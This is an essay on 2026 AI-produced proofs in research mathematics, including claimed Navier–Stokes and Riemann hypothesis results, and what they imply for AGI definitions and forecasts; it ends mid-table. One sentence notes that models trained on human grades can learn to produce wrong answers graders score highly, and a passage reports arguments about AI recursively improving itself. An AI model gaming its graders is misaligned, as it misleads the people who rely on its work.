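# AI-generated research mathematics and the arrival of artificial general intelligence: how the two forecasts are related

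## The 2026 results in mathematics and the question they raise

Research mathematics means finding and proving results that nobody knew before. In 2026 AI systems began to do this on problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's Claude model. Many people took the news as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching, meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most or all intellectual work. Whether it is such a sign depends on how closely the ability to prove new theorems is tied to that broader ability, and people who agree on all the facts about the mathematics disagree about that.

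### Proofs, open problems and Lean

A proof is a series of steps from accepted starting points to a new statement, each following by logic alone from what came before. An open problem is a precise question that nobody has answered with a proof, and it stays open however much other evidence there is for an answer.

The Riemann hypothesis shows the difference. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. This matters for the distribution of the primes. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before. But one can predict how common primes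 should be on average, and the hypothesis implies that the true count up to a number x stays close to that prediction, with an error of at most about √x times the logarithm of x. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found every one where Riemann expected it, but the problem stayed open because a single exception further out would have made the hypothesis false.

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. For a major result this takes months, and it sometimes fails. Yang-Hui He (2026) remarks in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that some papers in the very best journals are wrong. A computer can check a formal proof. The author writes every definition and step in a language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, and a program called the kernel confirms that each step obeys the rules of inference. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of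 mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. An author who lacks a step can type "sorry" in its place and carry on, and Lean marks the result as incomplete. Yang-Hui He gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement in Lean had "sorry" in place of a proof.

A proof checker's kernel can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the informal one. Somebody could prove something trivial and present it as a major theorem. A person still has to read the statement carefully, but it may be one line even when the proof is millions of lines long.

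### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The problems were hard, but the people who set them knew the answers. By May 2026 AI was producing results on well-known open questions, including the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

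The first of the really famous problems fell in September. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, had offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them. On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof and a formal one in Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

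∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an external force such as gravity. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed somewhere after a finite time.

The official statement of the Navier-Stokes problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, offers four versions, and a proof of any one of them counts. In versions A and B, the flow always stays smooth when there is no external force, A in unbounded space and B in a space that repeats periodically. In versions C and D, the flow breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, in the same two settings. OpenAI said that its system had proved C and D, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). That settles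 the prize problem as written, but A and C could both be true, since a fluid might blow up under a contrived force but stay smooth without one. Most specialists cared about the unforced problem, which is physically more natural, and it was still open when Howlett reported on the dispute in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* on 21 September. By then three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears once the force is removed, so its method can't solve the unforced problem.

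There was also a quarrel over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent almost a year on closely related equations, using both companies' models heavily. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved.

On 6 October OpenAI released "a broad range of new mathematical results". Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total, and press reports have given several. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in the accompanying repository at release, in 372 families of related results. The maintainers withdrew three a day later over a sign error, leaving 719. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and the maintainers warn that those without may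 contain mistakes. Quanta Magazine reported 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The number of families is a better guide to the model's ability than the number of manuscripts, and the number of attempts matters as much as either. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If a family corresponds to roughly one problem, which is only a guess, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. That is a remarkably high rate for open problems, but it also means that the published collection omits a much larger number of failures.

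A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline of the work, which starts from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

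Lean's maintainers certified the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers, some of them formally proved never to accept a false proof, accepted the argument. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from MIT, records one of those checkers verifying the whole proof in three minutes and fifteen seconds. At the University of Waterloo, Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

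The hypothesis is therefore proved, but progress in understanding why it is true has been quick but partial. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed the same kind of checks. The explanations in prose are less complete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it leaves unproved, and the short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) still omits a key arithmetic bound. Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI.

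### How the systems learn and work

Each system is built around a language model, a large neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including mathematics. This makes it fluent but not reliable. A second stage, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt a problem many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the network so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The results depend on how attempts are scored. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to produce wrong answers that they score highly. In mathematics, a program can often do the scoring by comparing a final number with the known answer or running a Lean proof through the kernel. Researchers call this kind of machine-checked training signal a verifiable reward. It lets a model practise on far more problems than people could mark. Models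 that reason at length are generally trained this way, but the details for the models behind the autumn results are not public.

Once trained, a model can run as an agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a Lean compiler and keeps notes. For the Millennium problems, OpenAI started with roughly 100 agents working at once and scaled up to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer. The Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), or something like a million books' worth of text, and cost millions of dollars in computing. The Lean version took another 17 hours. The same effort covered all six Millennium problems then open, including the Riemann hypothesis, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not expected to solve any. Not every result took so many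 agents. OpenAI says the October results needed, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the Riemann proof grew out of one expert's long collaboration with Claude.

### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a forecast of when something will happen. A proper timeline gives a probability for every year, though people often state only a single year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. The median is 2035, which means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, not that it will arrive in that year. The same forecaster would be only mildly surprised if it arrived by 2028.

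Two people can also share a median and disagree sharply about the near future, if one gives a 2% chance of arrival within a year and the other gives 15%. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before Alpöge's announcement, the median estimate for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 2035. That estimate was nine years off, but how bad the forecast was depends on the probability it gave to 2026, which the median alone does not show.

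The early arrival of AI-generated research mathematics is a reason to shift probability toward earlier years for AGI only to the extent that the same causes would also speed up AGI.

### Two readings of the results

On one reading, the abilities behind these results are also useful in many other fields. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and he cites the year's advances in software engineering and cybersecurity as further evidence. He thinks that within months the best systems may be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, bases his argument on how the systems are trained. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says the training methods should generalise to "anything you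 can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. Neither man claims that a system able to prove theorems is already general. They take skill at mathematics as a sign of skill at improving AI, which would then supply whatever abilities are still missing.

Yudkowsky also responds to the worry about selection. He grants that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results came from famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but he says people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign decades in advance. This argument has some force, since nobody chose the problem after seeing that AI could solve it. But it is weaker than it seems, because naming the problem in advance shows only what people believed about its link to dangerous AI, and they may have believed it only because every solver they knew of was human. The Riemann hypothesis was also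 not the only such marker. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as using it in the same way, but found on checking that Alexander had used P versus NP, which was still open.

The other reading is that mathematics is a special case. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, failed attempts use up only computing time, and a machine can certify success. Little other work is like that. No program can confirm in three minutes that a company has chosen the right strategy or that a doctor has weighed a patient's wishes properly, so AI lacks both the training signal and the freedom to make thousands of bad attempts. A simpler version of this reading is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier to prove than anyone expected. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, accepts this in a reply that Häggström quotes, but adds that radically more efficient AI algorithms might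 also be easier to find than expected. His reply is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that such algorithms exist. If the special-case reading is right, AI should keep improving quickly wherever a checker exists and much more slowly where people have to judge the result, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

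## What counts as AI doing research mathematics

The claim that AI can do research mathematics leaves a lot unspecified. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, offered a template for such claims in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (Tao, 2026). His template, shortened, is that some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks, in some fields, at some cost, with some supervision and some rate of success. A forecast must specify each "some" before anyone can score it. The kind of task and the amount of human help matter most here.

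### From set problems to new theory

AI performance is easiest to measure on contest problems, which are written so that a strong student can solve each one in an hour or two with standard methods. AI reached a gold-medal standard on them in 2025.

Research-level questions with known answers are harder. The research group Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark from them. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems, some of which would take a specialist days or longer, and kept most of them unpublished so that models could not have read the solutions. Each problem has a definite answer, often a number, that a program can easily check. However, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut that no referee would accept as a proof.

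A publishable theorem needs a complete argument. The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians began in February 2026, tests whether AI can produce one, using problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not published. *First Proof* (2026) describes its target as "the final and most well-specified stage of math research", when people already understand the question and its framework. The first ten problems were an informal trial, open to anyone for a week. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) made this a formal benchmark of four systems. According to Tao, referees passed at least one solution to seven of the second batch's ten problems.

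The latest results, dated 14 October, come from First Proof (2026), which gave each of five systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems with no human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. ProofCouncil, an academic harness (a program that organises many calls to models), solved nine using publicly available models from three companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without a harness, solved seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, about fifty times Astra's $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which runs on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Siege left five problems unanswered, which was sensible because the organisers had begun to deduct marks for wrong answers.

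ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. Some of that could be luck, since each batch has only ten problems and the problems change each time. The problems also had human proofs of at most twelve pages, whereas someone working on an open problem can't be sure that a short proof exists, or any proof at all.

Epoch also has benchmarks made of unsolved problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer and whose solutions a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a second benchmark, made of 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions. Bloom selected the 68 for interest and difficulty. Each of five models had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven out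 of ten problems in First Proof, solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other models solved none.

The low score partly reflects when Bloom chose the problems, because AI had already solved some of the easier ones by August 2026. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems without help, for a few hundred dollars each. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems in its October release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The fully solved problems make up roughly 6% of everything OpenAI tried. The systems, budgets and problems differed, but in each effort AI solved between 2% and 10% of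 the open problems that people gave it.

That is enough to overturn a field, but it is far from solving open problems on demand. Tao (2026) says in an October talk, *Math 2.0*, that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

All of these tests start after a person has chosen the question, and choosing it is a large part of research. A student who proves a dull theorem has done less than one who notices that an odd pattern in two distant fields deserves an explanation. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't work out what they need to know while they lack crucial understanding. If so, asking good questions depends on understanding earlier answers. A benchmark for choosing questions is hard to build because no program can certify that a question was worth asking, and experts may need years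 to agree that it was.

Building a new theory goes further still, because it means finding the definitions that make a subject tractable. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, ranks one theorem from an unpublished paper as his second best. He says its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. An AI that wrote this proof after being given the preliminaries and the statement would have done the easy part. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports a rough consensus at a Stanford symposium in May that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter were still human work.

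*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Tao among its authors, says that a benchmark score, a finished formalisation and a claim to have solved an open problem are different achievements, not successive levels of one ability. An AI that succeeds at a harder task has therefore not necessarily mastered the easier ones. The record supports this view. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis within weeks of a test in which referees marked even the best system down for poor exposition.

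### How much of the work people still do

An AI can help with any of these tasks while a person does nearly all of the work or hardly any of it. At one end, the AI is an assistant. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using models this way in his research at Université Paris Cité. He asks them for references, counterexamples and attempted proofs. When an argument looks promising, he has two or three other models look for mistakes in it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct. The models save him time, but he remains responsible for every step.

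Further along, a person supplies the plan and the AI carries it out. The plan may be a detailed outline with a few missing lemmas or only a hunch about which two techniques belong together, and the outline gives the AI much more help. "AI-assisted" covers both cases, so the term gives little information about the AI's contribution unless someone also describes the plan.

At the far end the AI works alone, which in practice means that nobody intervenes between the statement of the problem and the answer, as in First Proof's October test. People still choose the problem, set the budget and often write the harness. ProofCouncil's score therefore partly reflects the skill of the eight people who designed it, even though none of them worked on the proofs.

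Outsiders often can't tell where a famous result falls on this scale. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the people behind such results tend to know a lot of mathematics, and their unpublished prompts may have guided the search. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had released prompts for only ten of its October results. According to press reports, most of the collection came from single prompts, which would put it near the autonomous end, but a single prompt can be one line or a page of expert advice. Tao says that more and more solutions need no special expertise from the user. If he is right, this uncertainty matters less for recent results than for earlier ones.

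### The wording of the forecasts

In the AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers forecast when machines will be able to do various tasks, including two from mathematics. One is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove", and the other is to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The first is in some ways more demanding, even though journals publish thousands of theorems and only a handful of problems are that famous. It requires a machine to work reliably and independently and to choose what to prove, whereas a single proof could satisfy the second without any of these abilities.

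Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI system, "operating independently", will solve a Millennium Prize Problem or show it to be undecidable, and have the result "published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal". This criterion depends on an editorial decision as well as the AI's ability. Even a flawless proof that an AI produced on its own would not count until a journal published it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), does not require the AI to work autonomously. It asks for the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that assistance counts as substantial if a panel of five mathematicians in the field would agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important,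 and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The result can therefore count even if a human expert does most of the work. The article interviews Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a person with a record of highly accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) who also works on LEAP. He notes that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so.

This condition can delay a "yes" by years. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must come to accept the result. Clay judges acceptance by evidence such as other researchers' articles, conferences and awards. It decides only after this whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in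 the area, whose report informs the final decision. Clay can accept a less conventional publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, but the two-year wait still applies. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, Mayland counts seven years between publication and Clay's announcement.

Mayland concluded from this that a yes by LEAP's earliest date, the end of 2027, required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025 and Clay to approve it almost immediately. He put the probability at 2%. That was a sound forecast of the question as he read it, but it gives almost no information about AI's mathematical ability or whether AI would have a proof by the end of 2027.

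### Which definitions the Riemann proof meets

The main evidence on who did what is Levent Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge says he had been combining two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy setting, a much simpler version of the real problem. One of the ideas was new and, in his word, "shocking". He says he then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

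Alpöge's example of what Claude added starts from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built an auxiliary function that equals zero at each of them with high multiplicity, meaning that several of its derivatives are zero there too. The function's degree limits its number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, and each point accounts for several, so there can't be many points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for the ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge says there were tens of such contributions.

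On this account, a person chose the problem, the setting and the combination of ideas, and the AI worked out most of the proof from there. The AI did much more than fill in an outline, because the plan did not contain the decisive steps, but it did not work alone. There is some evidence that the guidance mattered, since OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in September. That comparison is rough, because Claude is a different model and the later work could build on one of OpenAI's October results. The account also comes from only one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

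An AI has met AI Impacts' task of solving a long-standing open problem, unless one insists that it work without a human partner. No AI has met the other task, which requires generating theorems and proving them autonomously and routinely, because Riemann posed the problem, Alpöge selected the approach, and there has been only one success.

The proof fails two of Metaculus's requirements, since Claude did not operate independently and no journal had published the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting the independence requirement, but it would also have to be published in a journal.

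It is hard to imagine the five number theorists on LEAP's panel denying that Claude's contribution was original and important. They might argue about whether people could have found a proof without it, but more than 160 years of failure strongly suggests that nobody would have done so soon. Clay's recognition is less certain. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted only a four-page note with the Lean code. Even if a journal had published a full paper on the day of the announcement, Clay's rules would not have allowed it to award the prize before late November 2028. For the question to resolve yes by the end of 2030, a paper would have to appear by the end of 2028.

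The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It also defends the unhurried pace of Clay's evaluations. Under the rules, only persons can receive prizes, and Clay must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. If Clay can't settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. A forecast that depends on the prize might therefore never resolve as "yes", even though the theorem is proved.

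Clay wrote the prize rules to reward lasting contributions to human mathematics, and they do that well, but they are a poor way to determine when AI acquires a capability.

### Generating proofs and digesting them

Clay's phrase about human understanding relates to a distinction in Tao's August essay, which divides work on an open problem into five stages. The first is producing a solution. He argues that solving as many problems as possible is not an adequate goal, because anyone can produce large numbers of wrong solutions, so someone must also verify each proof. A verified proof may still be unreadable, so someone must explain it. In the fourth stage, which Tao calls digestion, other mathematicians absorb the proof and use it in their own work. In the fifth, canonicalization, the result enters the textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks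 this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs far more than the later stages, so Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can write them up, and write-ups to arrive faster than referees can read them. He warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and something very close to that happened three months later.

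He complains that models, despite their nearly flawless grammar, often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the novel ones. Polishing can make this worse, because it removes the signs that a human author struggled with a lemma. These signs, such as an apology or an unusually careful paragraph, are usually present in human writing and show the reader where to slow down. First Proof's October results fit the more general complaint that AI writes badly. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

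One could argue that explaining proofs is just another task that AI will automate. The weeks after the Riemann announcement lend this some support. Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately", and within five days Luke Sernau's team and Claude had produced their much shorter Lean version. Rubinstein wrote his prose guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 overnight. Citation is improving too. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model, raised the number of adequately cited solutions from four to seven. Tao himself expects AI exposition to get considerably better.

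The shortened Lean proof is weaker evidence of an ability to explain mathematics than it looks, because a program can score shortening by counting lines and checking that the proof still compiles. Explanation has no such score. Length is a bad substitute, since the edition that Sernau's team calls readable is about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact edition the team also released. Rubinstein's guide is a better test of explanation, but it is still incomplete.

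The disagreement also depends on what digestion includes. If it means finding the key idea, removing the clutter and connecting the result to earlier work, AI can already do part of it and nothing obvious prevents it from doing the rest. But Tao also means that mathematicians accept the result and come to think with it. He says authors and their tools can't bring that about on their own, which is true almost by definition because it is something readers do. Slow readers would then hold back digestion even if AI wrote perfect textbooks. A more useful test of what AI can do would be to give mathematicians an AI's explanation of a new proof and see whether they can then use the proof's method on a problem of their own.

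## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Forecasts of AGI depend on their wording even more than forecasts about mathematics do. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People have since applied it both to a system as capable as one educated adult and to a system that could replace the whole workforce. The second standard is far higher, because no single person could do every job in the economy well.

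### Every task and every job

The AI Impacts surveys use the higher standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge whether such machines could exist, not whether anyone would use them. The definition covers manual work, such as wiring a house, as well as intellectual work, such as proving a theorem.

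Full automation of labour applies the same idea to occupations, and arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Yet the researchers' median date for full automation was about 70 years later than their median date for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the two questions. They suggest that the order of the questions may have mattered, because people asked about full automation had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers first. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs brings particular obstacles to mind. The gap shows that two nearly equivalent definitions can produce very different dates. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*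 (2023), different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap isn't evidence that anyone contradicted themselves.

Careful readers also confuse these definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain part of the 70 years, but the survey's instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND report also gives an older meaning of HLMI, from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This standard is much lower, since a machine could fail at a large minority of professions and still meet it.

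### Outperforming professionals at desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work. AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

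The cost condition is looser than HLMI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. The standard of comparison is also fixed at how professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise if AI tools make professionals better at their jobs. But the word "every" makes the definition demanding, because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fall short if it were a mediocre translator.

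Nobody could run a fair test in every occupation, so LEAP asks its panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Their answers are therefore partly forecasts of expert opinion, which could shift before or after the evidence justifies it.

A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, in which AGI arrives when a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the standard from strong professionals to the best person alive, but it no longer mentions every occupation. Mathematicians do only a small share of the world's non-physical work, so a system that was very bad at mathematics could meet the footnote's definition but not the main one.

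### A list of tests

Metaculus has a question about the first "general AI" system, which some 1,900 people have forecast, and its definition is a list of tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the rules. A single program must do all of the following:

- hold a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, without judges who are trying to expose it managing to do so
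- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, once someone has given it suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with no field below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

The program must also be "unified", so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. For example, a unified program should be able to explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car.

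The question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it would pass without demonstrating it, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. None of the four tests involves research mathematics.

### Breadth and depth as separate scales

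Each definition so far sets a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, instead rate a system on two scales (*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2023). The scales are performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

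The performance scale runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5. Level 1, "Emerging", means roughly the ability of an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the remaining thresholds: "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system must meet these thresholds across most tasks. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while general-purpose systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI".

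The generality scale is much coarser, with only two levels, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. The criticism is fair, because most of today's interesting systems are more general than a Go program but less general than a person.

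In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a different kind of measure. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose testing a system on each to find what percentage of people it outperforms. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so a system might do well here and still rank low against the skilled adults of the earlier scale. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. They give profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of several faculties, including attention and learning, did not yet exist.

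### A sum of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores real systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score". It bases the abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

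Mathematics is one of the ten abilities. It covers only arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, which each count for 2% of the total score. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025, with each ability scored out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
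| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These are still the project's latest scores. Hendrycks and colleagues listed only these two models on its website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still used their table. The systems behind the autumn's proofs have no score, but they could not have scored higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already had full marks in October 2025. The following year's progress in mathematics therefore could not raise the top mathematics score on this measure.

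*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up ability scores lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it cannot store new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. GPT-5 would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, because its score for memory storage is zero.

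*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out one advantage of the theory behind the list. Psychologists drew up the structure in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities that AI turns out to be bad at.

### A system that is superhuman only at mathematics

Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but does all other desk work about as well as an ordinary office worker. It can write a decent email and keep a spreadsheet in order, but it is no better at law, medicine or programming than a clerk with no training in those fields. It can't control a robot, and it costs much less than an employee.

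| Definition | Result for this system | Does AGI require research mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
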